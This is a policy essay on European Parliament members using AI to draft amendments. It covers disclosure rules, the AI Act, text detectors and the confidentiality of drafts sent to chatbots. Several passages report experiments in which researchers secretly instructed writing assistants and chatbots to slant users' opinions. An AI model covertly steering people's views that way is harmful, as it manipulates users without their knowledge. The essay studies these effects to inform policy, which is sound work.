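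Requiring a second member's signature would be gentler, and would at least make an MEP show her amendment to a colleague. But the copyright amendment with eight signatures suggests that colleagues often sign readily, and they may ask few questions.

Letting software reject amendments would be the worst option. Citino (2024), in a presentation on the Italian Chamber of Deputies, warns against using automated admissibility checks to block members' text in advance, such as "manifesto" amendments, which members table to put a position on record, knowing they will fail. Software that looks for amendments with no chance of success would remove these first, although they are part of the debate. Citino also warns that staff must not avoid responsibility by citing the AI's "decisions".

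### Data that would decide the matter

The Parliament publishes committee amendments with their dates and authors, so an outsider could count them for each file. A fair comparison would match each file since 2023 with earlier ones of similar length and subject, at the same stage of the parliamentary term. It would also count the separate points the amendments raise, since fifty amendments to one deadline take far less negotiating than fifty unrelated changes.

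Researchers would need to know which offices use AI before they could attribute a rise in amendments to it. The introduction of the EPGenAI Hub, the Parliament's own AI platform, could help them find out. The Parliament was testing the Hub in July and expected to begin the rollout as early as September. If the administration chooses some offices by lot to get access months before others, researchers can compare how many amendments each group tables. The difference would understate AI's effect, because offices still waiting for the Hub could keep using ChatGPT, but a large gap would be hard to explain in any other way.

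To show whether debate suffers, the committees would still have to record how often the negotiators on each file meet, how many contested points they discuss and how many they leave to a vote without discussion. If amendments crowd out debate, each point should get less discussion on files with more separate points. If the negotiators simply meet more often, the amendments take up more of their time, and the Parliament could decide whether that is worthwhile.

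Testing the claim about bargaining would require an experiment. Researchers could give parliamentary assistants the same proposal, have half of them draft amendments with AI and half without, and then have them negotiate in pairs. Observers who didn't know who had used AI would record whether each assistant could explain her text, what she offered in exchange, and whether the pair reached a compromise that both still supported a week later. A third group could draft with AI after being told they would have to defend every amendment. If this group negotiated as well as those who wrote unaided, the Parliament would have less reason to restrict AI drafting and more reason to question members about the amendments they table.

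## Whether a writing tool sways the lawmaker who uses it

A chatbot that drafts an MEP's amendment may also shape her opinion of it, even if she can defend the amendment in every meeting. Griera (2026), in *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*, describes the speech as a warning against overreliance on AI in decision-making, which covers more than drafting. Metsola wants members to keep the judgement for themselves, but even a member who uses AI only for legal research may base her judgement on the AI's findings.

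A lawmaker might absorb opinions from the text a model suggests, or trust its answer over her own check (automation bias). If hundreds of offices use the same few models, their wording and ideas may also become more alike.

### Opinions in suggested text

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. Whenever the others paused, they saw suggestions from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in both directions.

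Laziness explains little of the assistant's influence, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Few noticed its slant, and even among people it contradicted, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

Several of the same researchers tested the idea again with newer models and more divisive topics. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes most fully in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, people who wrote about standardised school tests with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the 30% or so who accepted none of its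 words. People who instead read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not change. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference.

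These experiments show what a deliberately slanted tool can do within minutes, but nobody has shown that the effect lasts. They also tested autocomplete, which interrupts writers mid-thought. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this timing matters because a suggestion directs writers' attention just as they are deciding what to say next. An MEP who asks a chatbot for a finished amendment isn't interrupted in this way.

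*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. A model then wrote its own version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or just a rating of how far they agreed. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and mostly made small changes. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

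Readers who didn't know which text was which rated the writers of the AI versions as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale. The experiment did not test whether the writers' own views changed. In committee, though, the impression alone could do harm, because a shadow rapporteur who reads an overconfident justification may think its author is less open to compromise than she really is. A short conversation between the two would correct that impression.

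Starting from a finished paragraph roughly halved the average distortion compared with starting from only a rating. This supports the habit of Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

### Covert and open argument

Chatbots can also change minds by arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, randomly assigned people to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, usually about British policy. Across nearly 20,000 conversations, the AI moved opinions about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, according to Tadepalli's (2026) summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Its advantage came mainly from how much information it supplied, which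 is also what an MEP wants from a research tool.

Tadepalli argues that this power has left no visible trace outside experiments. A field experiment published eight days after his essay supports this claim. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the two effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

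The covert effect is only about a sixth of the one that Jakesch and colleagues measured in 2023. The most likely reason is that people had less exposure. An economic policy may seldom come up in everyday use, whereas people in the writing experiments spent several minutes writing an argument on the survey topic and answered the survey soon afterwards. An MEP drafting amendments is more like them, because she has chosen the subject and may work on it all afternoon. The field experiment is therefore reassuring about members using a chatbot for emails and travel plans, but it is weaker evidence about drafting.

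An MEP may also ask a chatbot for the best case against her three-month deadline, a sensible use that Barry Andrews lists as acceptable. This is the kind of conversation that moved people most, though she at least knows that the case will be one-sided. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, a chatbot persuaded people less when a label disclosed its persuasive intent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that general warnings also helped in conversations. Warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, perhaps because people find it easier to resist an opponent's argument than a suggested ending to their own sentence.

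*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) gives some support to Metsola's preference for debate with a colleague. The researchers had people discuss matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner they believed to be either a person or an AI. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. If MEPs behave the same way, they test their opinions harder against a colleague than against a chatbot, even when both make the same points. However, few people care much about when to exercise, and MEPs may argue harder over a law.

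### Which way the models lean

An ordinary drafting tool has no secret instruction to favour one side, so any political push must come from leanings it acquired in training. Researchers have tested models for such leanings in European politics, and the results vary by model and language. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) asked models to choose between left-wing and right-wing candidates and found a clear lean to the left, though Mistral Large showed no clear preference in the Italian, Polish and Belgian elections. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models with the parties in the European Parliament and found that the match depended on the language. Most models took firmer positions in German than in English, so a German and an Irish MEP could get politically different text from the same tool.

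Two other papers tested how well models predict MEPs' votes. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o was right about 86% of the time for Identity and Democracy, a far-right group in the last Parliament, but only 66% for the Greens. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used other models and found nearly the reverse, with the Greens among the easiest groups to predict and Identity and Democracy among the hardest. Neither result shows that a model prefers one group, since a model can forecast a group's votes well simply because the group votes predictably.

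How people access a model can also change how it responds. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused 10% of questions about the 2024 European election when they were entered by hand, but none when they were sent through the API, the connection that other software uses. If the Parliament's own platform uses an API, tests of the public chatbot may not reflect what members see.

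All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the lean of the models that MEPs use today is unknown. A lean would matter little to a member who already wants a shorter deadline and asks for help with the wording. It could influence her more when she asks what is wrong with a proposal, because it could affect which faults the model lists.

A political group could replace a writing tool's unwanted political lean with its own. In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) further trained a model on speeches by each European party, and its answers to a questionnaire on EU policy moved substantially towards that party's positions. Such a tool would suit a group's advisers, but members who used it to test their ideas would mostly get their own party line back.

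### Trusting a wrong answer

In legal research, which has right and wrong answers more often than politics does, automation bias is the bigger worry. The most striking evidence comes from a medical experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

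The researchers had first built up trust with ten correct suggestions. An assistant who trusts a chatbot on fishing rules because it did well on the GDPR is in a similar position.

Other research suggests that professionals are less easily swayed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias where experts did tasks from their own jobs than where paid online workers judged matters they had no stake in. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. But the radiologists were also experts at their own work, so expertise is no guarantee against being swayed. And the person in an MEP's office who asks a chatbot a legal question may have no legal training.

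People also defer more to a machine when its answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a problem for legal advice, because if the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to refute one answer, an MEP's assistant with an hour will be strongly tempted to believe it.

MEPs may be less easily swayed by a writing tool if they have to answer for the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. An MEP who expects hostile questions from seven other negotiators has a good reason to check the tool's output. In the randomised experiment *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who made their own judgement before seeing AI advice were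 less likely to follow misleading advice. An MEP could likewise write down what she thinks the law requires before she asks the tool, provided she knows enough to have a view.

### Party lines, advisers and settled views

Nobody seems to have published an experiment of this kind with legislators or their staff. The findings above come from members of the public, cadets, teachers and doctors, so applying them to politicians means extrapolating. Politicians differ from these groups in some ways that could make them easier to sway and in others that could make them harder to sway.

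MEPs have firmer opinions than the participants in the study by Jakesch and colleagues, which deliberately used a subject on which few people are entrenched. An MEP who has campaigned on migration for ten years is unlikely to change her mind because of a suggested sentence. Baekgaard and colleagues found in 2019 that Danish local politicians misread figures that contradicted their ideology, and relied on their prior attitudes even more when given more evidence. Such stubbornness makes politicians harder for a chatbot to sway, whether its suggestions are slanted or correct.

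But most amendments concern narrower points than migration in general, such as reporting deadlines, definitions and exceptions for small agencies. A member may have no opinion on these until she reads the file, so here she is more like the people in the experiments than her experience suggests.

Party discipline limits the damage at the vote, but it helps less when the group is settling its position. A shadow rapporteur and a policy adviser often work out the group's line on a file before the other members have looked at it. If a chatbot sways that adviser, party discipline spreads the effect to the whole group. Advisers can catch a member's mistakes, but in many offices they are the ones using the tool.

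### The same adviser in many offices

People have always influenced MEPs. An MEP's assistant chooses which arguments to put in a briefing, and an official decides which options are realistic. A chatbot may even be more neutral than a trade association, because it has no client to represent.

This reply is right about any single office, where a good model probably steers the member no worse than many humans do. But a member knows which way a lobbyist is pushing and can discount it, and the disclosure experiment suggests that people do. She can't discount a model's bias if neither she nor its developer has measured it.

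A tool's overall influence also depends on how many offices use it. Suppose human advisers shift the opinions of 100 MEPs by five points each, in random directions. Most of the shifts cancel out, and the average opinion typically moves by about half a point (5 ÷ √100). If one model shifts all 100 by five points in the same direction, the average moves by the full five. Real lobbyists don't push at random, and one well-funded industry can reach most of a committee. But its opponents lobby too, whereas both sides may be using the same chatbot.

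The Parliament's EPGenAI Hub is to offer Meta's Llama, Mistral Small, Claude Sonnet, ChatGPT and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, according to Collins (2026), in *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’*. A choice of models should help where they differ, and they differ at least in persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

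Being able to choose between models helps less where they all distort writing in the same way. Röttger and colleagues tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and no two of them significantly distorted how the writers came across in opposite directions. Readers also rated the AI-assisted paragraphs as more alike than the unaided ones on 22 of 29 measures, including how confident the writers seemed. The models made writers seem more extreme in the opinions they already held, rather than pulling everyone towards one political position. Heavy use in the Parliament could therefore make amendments sound more alike while making the political groups appear further apart.

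Convergence can also favour some members' ways of writing over others'. In an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, AI suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. Some convergence would be welcome among MEPs, because amendments have to fit the style of EU law anyway, including standard wording such as "shall publish within three months".

If forty offices asked a model what was wrong with a proposal and it gave them all the same five faults, a sixth might go unmentioned, even if it was serious.

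## Whether voters can be told, and whether rules can bind MEPs

If forty offices take their objections to a proposal from the same AI model, neither the rapporteur nor the public can tell. Metsola wants people to know when AI has played a part. Members would have to disclose this voluntarily or be required to by a rule, and no such rule exists yet.

### The rules in November 2026

Rules from 2024 require the Parliament's staff to label work they do with AI. According to Stanciuc, MEPs don't have to disclose that they used AI when they table an amendment, submit a question or give a speech. An official who uses a chatbot to summarise 370 amendments must therefore label the summary, even if MEPs used a chatbot to write the amendments without disclosing it.

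The Parliament employs accredited assistants, but they write for MEPs, who don't have to label AI-drafted text. Neither Stanciuc nor Le Monde Informatique, which reports that the administration is revising the 2024 rules, mentions whether "staff" includes these assistants. This matters because assistants type up so many amendments. Even if the rules do cover them, an MEP could delete her assistant's label before tabling the text.

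On 4 November Chiocchetti summed up the planned guidelines in three rules: be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools, and check AI output before sharing it. Undisclosed AI use is harder to notice than a failure to check. A citation of a law that does not exist is good evidence that nobody checked the text, but an amendment without a label looks the same whether or not its author used AI.

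The administration still had to present the guidelines to the Parliament's leadership, probably the Bureau. By 5 December there was no public report that the leadership had adopted them.

In COSAC's survey early in 2026, before the committee chairs complained, seven respondents, including the Parliament, named the lack of a formal AI policy, or the difficulty of adopting one, among their main challenges. The Parliament had trained only its staff in AI, while seven other chambers had trained their members too.

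### From guidelines to a duty

MEPs are not employees, and nobody may instruct them. Under Rule 2 of the July 2025 Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2025), they exercise their mandate "freely and independently". This free mandate protects an MEP from a government or party that wants to dictate her vote. A member who dislikes the guidelines could argue that it also protects how she prepares her amendments.

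The argument is weak against a duty to disclose, because an MEP who has to disclose that a chatbot suggested a three-month deadline can still propose that deadline. According to the European Parliament's overview of recent reforms, MEPs must already publish their meetings with lobbyists and with officials from non-EU countries. That duty met the same objection. *Lobbying Transparency versus “freedom of the mandate”*, a paper from the Parliament's Greens/EFA group, answered it by quoting the legal provisions, which protect members' votes and opinions and do not mention secrecy. The group was campaigning for the duty, but its reading fits the text.

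A ban on drafting with AI would be harder to defend, because it would restrict how members do their work. Rule 11 provides for a Code of Conduct on integrity and transparency, but the code may not otherwise restrict members in the exercise of their office (European Parliament, 2025).

A duty compatible with the free mandate must still come from a body with the power to impose it. The Bureau can decide which software runs on the Parliament's computers and what staff must do. It could probably add a box marked "AI helped to write this" to the form for tabling amendments. But members' right to table amendments comes from the Rules of Procedure, so officials would have no clear ground for refusing an amendment whose author left the box empty.

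Stanciuc writes that the Parliament "may" need to change the Rules of Procedure to bind MEPs, whereas Le Monde Informatique presents the change as necessary. The proposal would go through the constitutional affairs committee (AFCO) and then to the plenary, where the EU treaties require a majority of all members, or 361 of 720 if every seat is filled. Amending the Code of Conduct requires the same majority, so putting the duty there would not make it easier to pass.

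In a vote on a rule change, staying away or abstaining has the same effect as voting no. In the 12 November vote on AI and the EU's institutions, 598 members took part. At that turnout, a rule change would need the support of 60% of those taking part. The resolution received 405 votes, 44 more than a rule change would need. But it required nothing of its supporters personally, and some of them might not support a label on their own amendments.

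Recent changes give an idea of how long it would take:

| Change to the Rules | Started | Plenary vote |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity and transparency | President's letter, 9 March 2023 | 13 September 2023 |
| General reform, with 116 amendments to the Rules | Working group, January 2023 | 10 April 2024 |
| Appointments to EU agencies | President's letter, 7 November 2025 | 28 April 2026 |

The dates come from the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure with a view to strengthening integrity* (2023) and *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure concerning appointments to Union agencies* (2026), and from a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). The two narrower changes each took about six months. If Metsola wrote such a letter in December 2026, MEPs could plausibly vote on a labelling rule in June 2027. However, the 2023 change followed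 a corruption scandal, which gave members a strong reason to hurry.

When members changed the Rules in 2023, they also empowered the Bureau to adopt the implementing measures. The same approach would be useful for AI: the plenary could pass one sentence requiring disclosure and let the Bureau define what counts, so members would not need 361 votes whenever the tools change.

### Penalties

An MEP who conceals her use of AI currently risks no penalty, because she has no duty to disclose it. If members created one, they could enforce it with the existing penalties. Rule 183 (numbered Rule 176 in European Parliament, 2023) requires the President to issue a reasoned decision imposing an appropriate penalty for serious breaches of the standards of conduct. Penalties include a reprimand, loss of the daily allowance and temporary suspension from parliamentary activities.

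Most of the well-known penalties against MEPs are for disruption. In October 2024 Metsola took seven days' allowance from the Romanian MEP Diana Iovanovici Şoşoacă for disrupting a debate, and suspended her from plenary activities, according to the European Parliament's *Sankcije* (2024). At that year's rate of €350 a day, that came to €2,450. The case of the Spanish MEP Alvise Pérez is a closer precedent. He lost allowance for breaching a duty to be transparent about his activities, according to Agence Europe's *Poland’s Grzegorz Braun and Spain’s Alvise Pérez penalised* (2025). Metsola can therefore penalise a member for failing to disclose something if a rule required disclosure.

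The courts limit a President's power to penalise MEPs. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled penalties against the Polish MEP Janusz Korwin-Mikke for offensive remarks in plenary, because the remarks had not disrupted the sitting. A penalty for failing to label an amendment as AI-written would be easier to defend, since it would not punish the amendment's content. But the President would have to give reasons, and for that she would need evidence that AI had written the text.

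### Whether the AI Act reaches an amendment

Article 50 of the EU's own AI Act has imposed a labelling duty since August 2026. Anyone who uses AI in their work to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if the text is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

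An amendment is public and concerns a matter of public interest, but it fits the definition poorly because its purpose is to change a draft law and the public is not its main audience. A written question also fits poorly, because it is meant to get information from the Commission. A plenary speech fits better, because members often speak for voters at home and the Parliament publishes what they say. Opinion pieces and newsletters fit best.

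The exception then excludes most of the remaining cases. An MEP who reads a chatbot's draft and publishes it under her name has reviewed it and is responsible for it. The AI Act does not specify how carefully she must read it. Article 50 would most plausibly apply to an MEP whose website automatically publishes a chatbot's accounts of plenary votes without anyone reading them first.

Enforcement would be difficult even there. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions under the AI Act, but a single MEP is not an institution. MEPs are also immune from inquiries and legal proceedings over opinions they express while performing their duties, such as in speeches.

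Article 50 also requires AI providers to mark generated text in a way that software can read. In March 2026 MEPs backed a compliance deadline of 2 November 2026, earlier than the Commission's proposed 2 February 2027, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. In principle, such marks could let the Parliament's software recognise AI text when a member submits it. But a common method slightly biases the model's word choices towards a hidden pattern. Software needs many words to detect the pattern, and rewriting or translation can erase it.

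### How well anyone can detect AI text

Without reliable marks, the Parliament would have to judge from the writing itself whether AI was used. Researchers can estimate how much of a large collection of text came from AI far more reliably than they can tell whether a single amendment did.

For a collection, they compare how often certain words occur. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of the justifications that MEPs wrote before ChatGPT, and in 5% of those that a model writes on request. If it appears in 2% of this year's justifications, the share *a* that came from a model follows from

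2% = *a* × 5% + (1 − *a*) × 1%, so *a* = 25%.

Real studies combine many words, so that one fashionable phrase can't distort the result. Weixin Liang and colleagues used this approach in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) to estimate that by late 2024 AI had written or substantially modified about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases.

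The evidence about parliaments is weaker. In September 2025 Tom Tugendhat, a British Conservative MP, mocked colleagues in the House of Commons for beginning speeches with "I rise to speak", an American phrase he blamed on ChatGPT. He may well have been right, but politicians also copy phrases from each other.

European Parliament amendments are public, but there appears to be no published estimate of how many AI has written. The justifications would be the best place to look, because the amendments themselves are full of standard wording, such as "shall publish", that both people and models use. Researchers would also need each justification in its original language, because a translator's choice of words would make AI writing harder to detect.

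Judging a single text is much harder, and early detectors did it badly. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI. Most MEPs who write in English are also using a second language.

Detectors have improved since. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested commercial detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), and the best, Pangram, made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages. People with practice can do well too. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) asked five people who often use ChatGPT for writing to judge whether 300 articles were AI-generated, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one. This makes it more believable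 that the committee chairs had learnt to recognise AI drafting styles.

But those judges had whole articles to read, while the decisive part of an amendment may be only three words, such as "within three months". No detector can establish who thought of a phrase that short.

A detector that is usually right can still produce many false accusations. Suppose AI wrote 37 of the 370 amendments to the copyright report, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would flag 33 AI-written amendments and 17 that people wrote, so a third of the accusations would be false. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about three amendments on this one file. That accuracy may be good enough for research or for deciding which texts to check first, but it is a poor basis for taking away an elected member's allowance.

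### What honesty costs a member

A labelling rule that nobody can enforce depends on members being honest about their use of AI, and disclosing AI use seems to reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, businesses and others who did or did not disclose that they had used AI. People consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed it. For instance, students' trust in a professor who disclosed using AI for grading fell by about 16%.

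The loss of trust occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so MEPs could not expect voters to forgive a label merely because the Rules required it. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI. Silence is therefore a gamble. Suppose that disclosure costs a member 16 points of trust and exposure costs her 24, a figure chosen only for illustration. Silence then pays as long as

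chance of exposure < 16 ÷ 24 ≈ 67%.

For a short amendment with correct citations, the chance of exposure is far below 67%. A member who thinks only of her reputation will not disclose that she used AI, and colleagues who label their amendments will look worse than she does. Occasional spot checks would make little difference.

It is uncertain whether voters would react as strongly to an amendment. Students have a personal stake in who grades their essays, but few voters will read a committee amendment. Political opponents will read them, though, and could easily turn a list of labelled amendments into a press release accusing an MEP of letting ChatGPT write the law.

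Experiments closer to politics are more encouraging. In *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch studied letters from American legislators to constituents. They found that AI-assisted replies with human oversight could earn more trust than the generic automatic replies that many offices send. People may therefore compare AI with what they would otherwise get. If so, a label disclosing AI use may disappoint voters who imagine MEPs writing each clause themselves more than voters who know that assistants and lobbyists write much of the text.

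A label also seems to have little effect on whether readers accept an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and labeling them as AI-written did not significantly reduce this. Disclosing a chatbot's persuasive *intent* did help in the UK experiment, perhaps because it gave people a reason to distrust the argument, which knowing that AI helped to write it does not.

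On present evidence, a label may damage an honest member's reputation without making anyone read her amendment more critically. Labels are easier to justify inside the Parliament, where a lawyer who knows that a legal claim came from a chatbot can ask for the source before spending two days on it.

### Translating, shortening and inventing

Any rule also has to settle how much AI help requires a label. An MEP whose amendment would make agencies publish their results within three months instead of six might have used AI in one of three ways. She might have written the amendment in Latvian and had AI translate it into English. She might have had AI cut her 120-word justification to 60 words. Or she might have asked a chatbot what was wrong with the article, read in its answer that six months was too long, and typed "three months" herself.

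The French Senate has a threshold that one can try out on her. Under the charter in the French Senate's *Pour un usage éthique au service de l’activité sénatoriale* (2025), staff must tell the recipients when they produced something mostly with the help of AI. If "mostly" refers to the share of the text that AI produced, the results are odd:

| What AI does | Who supplies the wording | Who supplies the idea | Label? |
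|---|---|---|---|
| Translates the amendment | AI | The MEP | Yes |
| Shortens the justification | Mainly the MEP | The MEP | Probably not |
| Suggests the deadline | The MEP | AI | No |

The test requires a label for the use that matters least to voters, but not for the one that worried Metsola. The French charter seems designed to avoid this problem, because it also requires staff to disclose AI use when the results help to establish conclusions. That rule would probably cover the suggested deadline.

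For MEPs, a public label would make most sense when AI supplied a rule, figure or exception that the member had not already decided on. Translation would not need one, though a private note would help the Parliament's translators, who could then work from the Latvian original instead of a machine's English. Shortening a text would not need a public label either, unless it changed the meaning. If AI dropped the exception for small agencies from the amendment itself, the MEP would have a new proposal, and she ought to notice that before tabling it.

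A test based on where an idea came from would address the right issue, but nobody could check the result. The origin can also be unclear in practice. An MEP might ask AI for arguments against six months, reject four of them, discuss the fifth with a colleague and agree with him on three months. She may then not know where the idea came from. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring a label only when the member took a proposal from AI largely unchanged, though some cases would remain doubtful.

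Rapporteurs could disclose their use of AI in the declarations of input they already make, for example by writing "A chatbot suggested the deadline in amendment 12." This would be more informative than a general label, and it would treat AI like other outside influences. But only rapporteurs make these declarations, so an ordinary member could still table forty amendments without disclosing where they came from.

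### What other parliaments require

Other parliaments have mostly made rules for their employees, which avoids the question of the free mandate:

| Parliament | Whom the rules cover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Polish Sejm (lower house) | Staff of its Chancellery | Binding since 14 November 2025 |
| French Senate | Staff | Charter adopted on 15 May 2025 |
| Belgian Chamber and Senate | Their administrations | Joint charter |
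| Spanish parliament | Use within the parliament | Awaiting final approval in February 2026 |
| Italian Chamber of Deputies | Members | Draft of 30 July 2026 |

The Polish rules cover every AI system that staff use for the Chancellery, including AI features in ordinary office software. According to COSAC, an annex gives examples of permitted and forbidden uses. These would help MEPs more than a general call for openness, because the hard part is knowing whether a particular use counts. The charter of the Belgian Chamber and Senate commits the two administrations to using AI responsibly but, like the Polish rules, does not cover elected members.

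Spain's guidelines draw on those of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), which parliamentary staff and technology specialists from many countries helped to write. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy finalised its older guidelines in April 2024 and warned that nobody could fully predict how parliaments would use AI. Neither organisation can bind a parliament or its members, so the influence of their guidelines depends on parliamentary administrations using them, as Spain's did with the IPU's.

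The Italian Chamber has gone furthest towards rules for elected members. Its 33-page draft is addressed to them directly, and a committee under the Chamber's vice-president, Anna Ascani, was due to adopt it in September, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The duty to be transparent applies "where necessary", according to an interview about the guidelines in the same newspaper. Members would therefore not have to label every spelling correction, but they would decide for themselves when disclosure is necessary, and the research on trust suggests that many will choose not to disclose.

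France is the most useful comparison because its Senate began with staff and then moved towards the people who write amendments. According to a presentation by the French Senate (2026), the Senate wanted a framework after assessing "underground" uses of AI, which suggests that people were already using it without permission. In July 2025, Senate vice-president Pierre Ouzoulias put a charter for senators' assistants on the agenda, according to the French Senate's *Compte rendu des travaux du Bureau du Sénat* (2025).

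A year later, private companies were selling AI tools for drafting amendments and bills. According to the French Senate's *Compte rendu des travaux du Bureau du Sénat* (2026), another vice-president, Sylvie Vermeillet, warned of obstruction, legally fragile texts and dependence on those companies. She proposed a framework for senators' use of AI, with some rules going into their ethics guide, and wanted the Senate to build its own drafting assistant. The Senate's Bureau took note of these ideas but did not adopt them.

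At the same meeting, Ouzoulias reported that the charter for assistants might require them to declare their use of AI to the senator who employs them. This would not directly inform the public, so it falls short of what Metsola asked for. But the senator would know which amendments to read closely and could answer truthfully if a colleague asked where one came from. Nobody would lose votes because of such a declaration, which removes the main reason for silence. The European Parliament could probably introduce the same duty without finding 361 votes, because it employs the MEPs' accredited assistants itself.

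## Whether confidential drafts are safe in AI tools

An assistant who tells an MEP that a chatbot helped with an amendment also reveals that the text has been on an outside company's servers. That hardly matters if the Parliament is about to publish the amendment. But assistants also handle unfinished compromises, legal advice and letters from constituents, and AI is just as useful for summarising or rewording those.

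### What happens to a pasted draft

The models behind the leading chatbots are too large for a phone or laptop, so they run in data centres. When an MEP's assistant pastes a draft into ChatGPT, her browser sends the whole text there. Encryption protects it on the way, but the provider's computers have to decrypt it to produce an answer. The provider usually stores the conversation too, so she can return to it and the company can investigate misuse.

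Business contracts usually bar the provider from training future models on users' conversations, while many free and personal accounts allow it unless the user changes a setting. The European Commission's 2023 *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned that a provider could use what staff typed to generate later answers, which might make it public.

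A model trained on a confidential draft could later reproduce it, but this is probably the smaller risk. Models mostly reproduce a text word for word when it appeared many times in their training data, and a parliamentary assistant's draft compromise would appear once. New models also take months to train and release, and the compromise may be public by then.

The stored copy is more worrying, because hackers could steal it and a court or government could demand it. Deleting a chat doesn't always erase it. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep even chats users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security had sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas for information about people who criticised the Trump administration. Meta, Google and Reddit reportedly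 complied in several cases without a judge's approval. A provider therefore can't promise to keep an MEP's chats from its own authorities, though none of this shows that a government has read any.

### Which papers are sensitive

How much harm a leak does depends on who would gain from reading the text early, and for how long:

| Paper | Who could use a leak | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment not yet tabled | Rival groups, lobbyists | The committee publishes it |
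| Draft compromise | Anyone who wants to break up the majority behind it | The committee votes |
| Position for the trilogue | The Council | The negotiators reach a deal |
| Legal Service opinion | Anyone planning to challenge the law in court | Possibly years later |
| Letter from a constituent | Anyone who wants to harm or embarrass the writer | Indefinitely |

Suppose the committee has agreed that agencies must publish their results within four months, and the rapporteur has noted privately that she would accept five. If the Council's negotiators learn this, they have no reason to settle for four. Her note is one line long and names nobody, so a hurried assistant or a filter for personal data probably wouldn't stop it.

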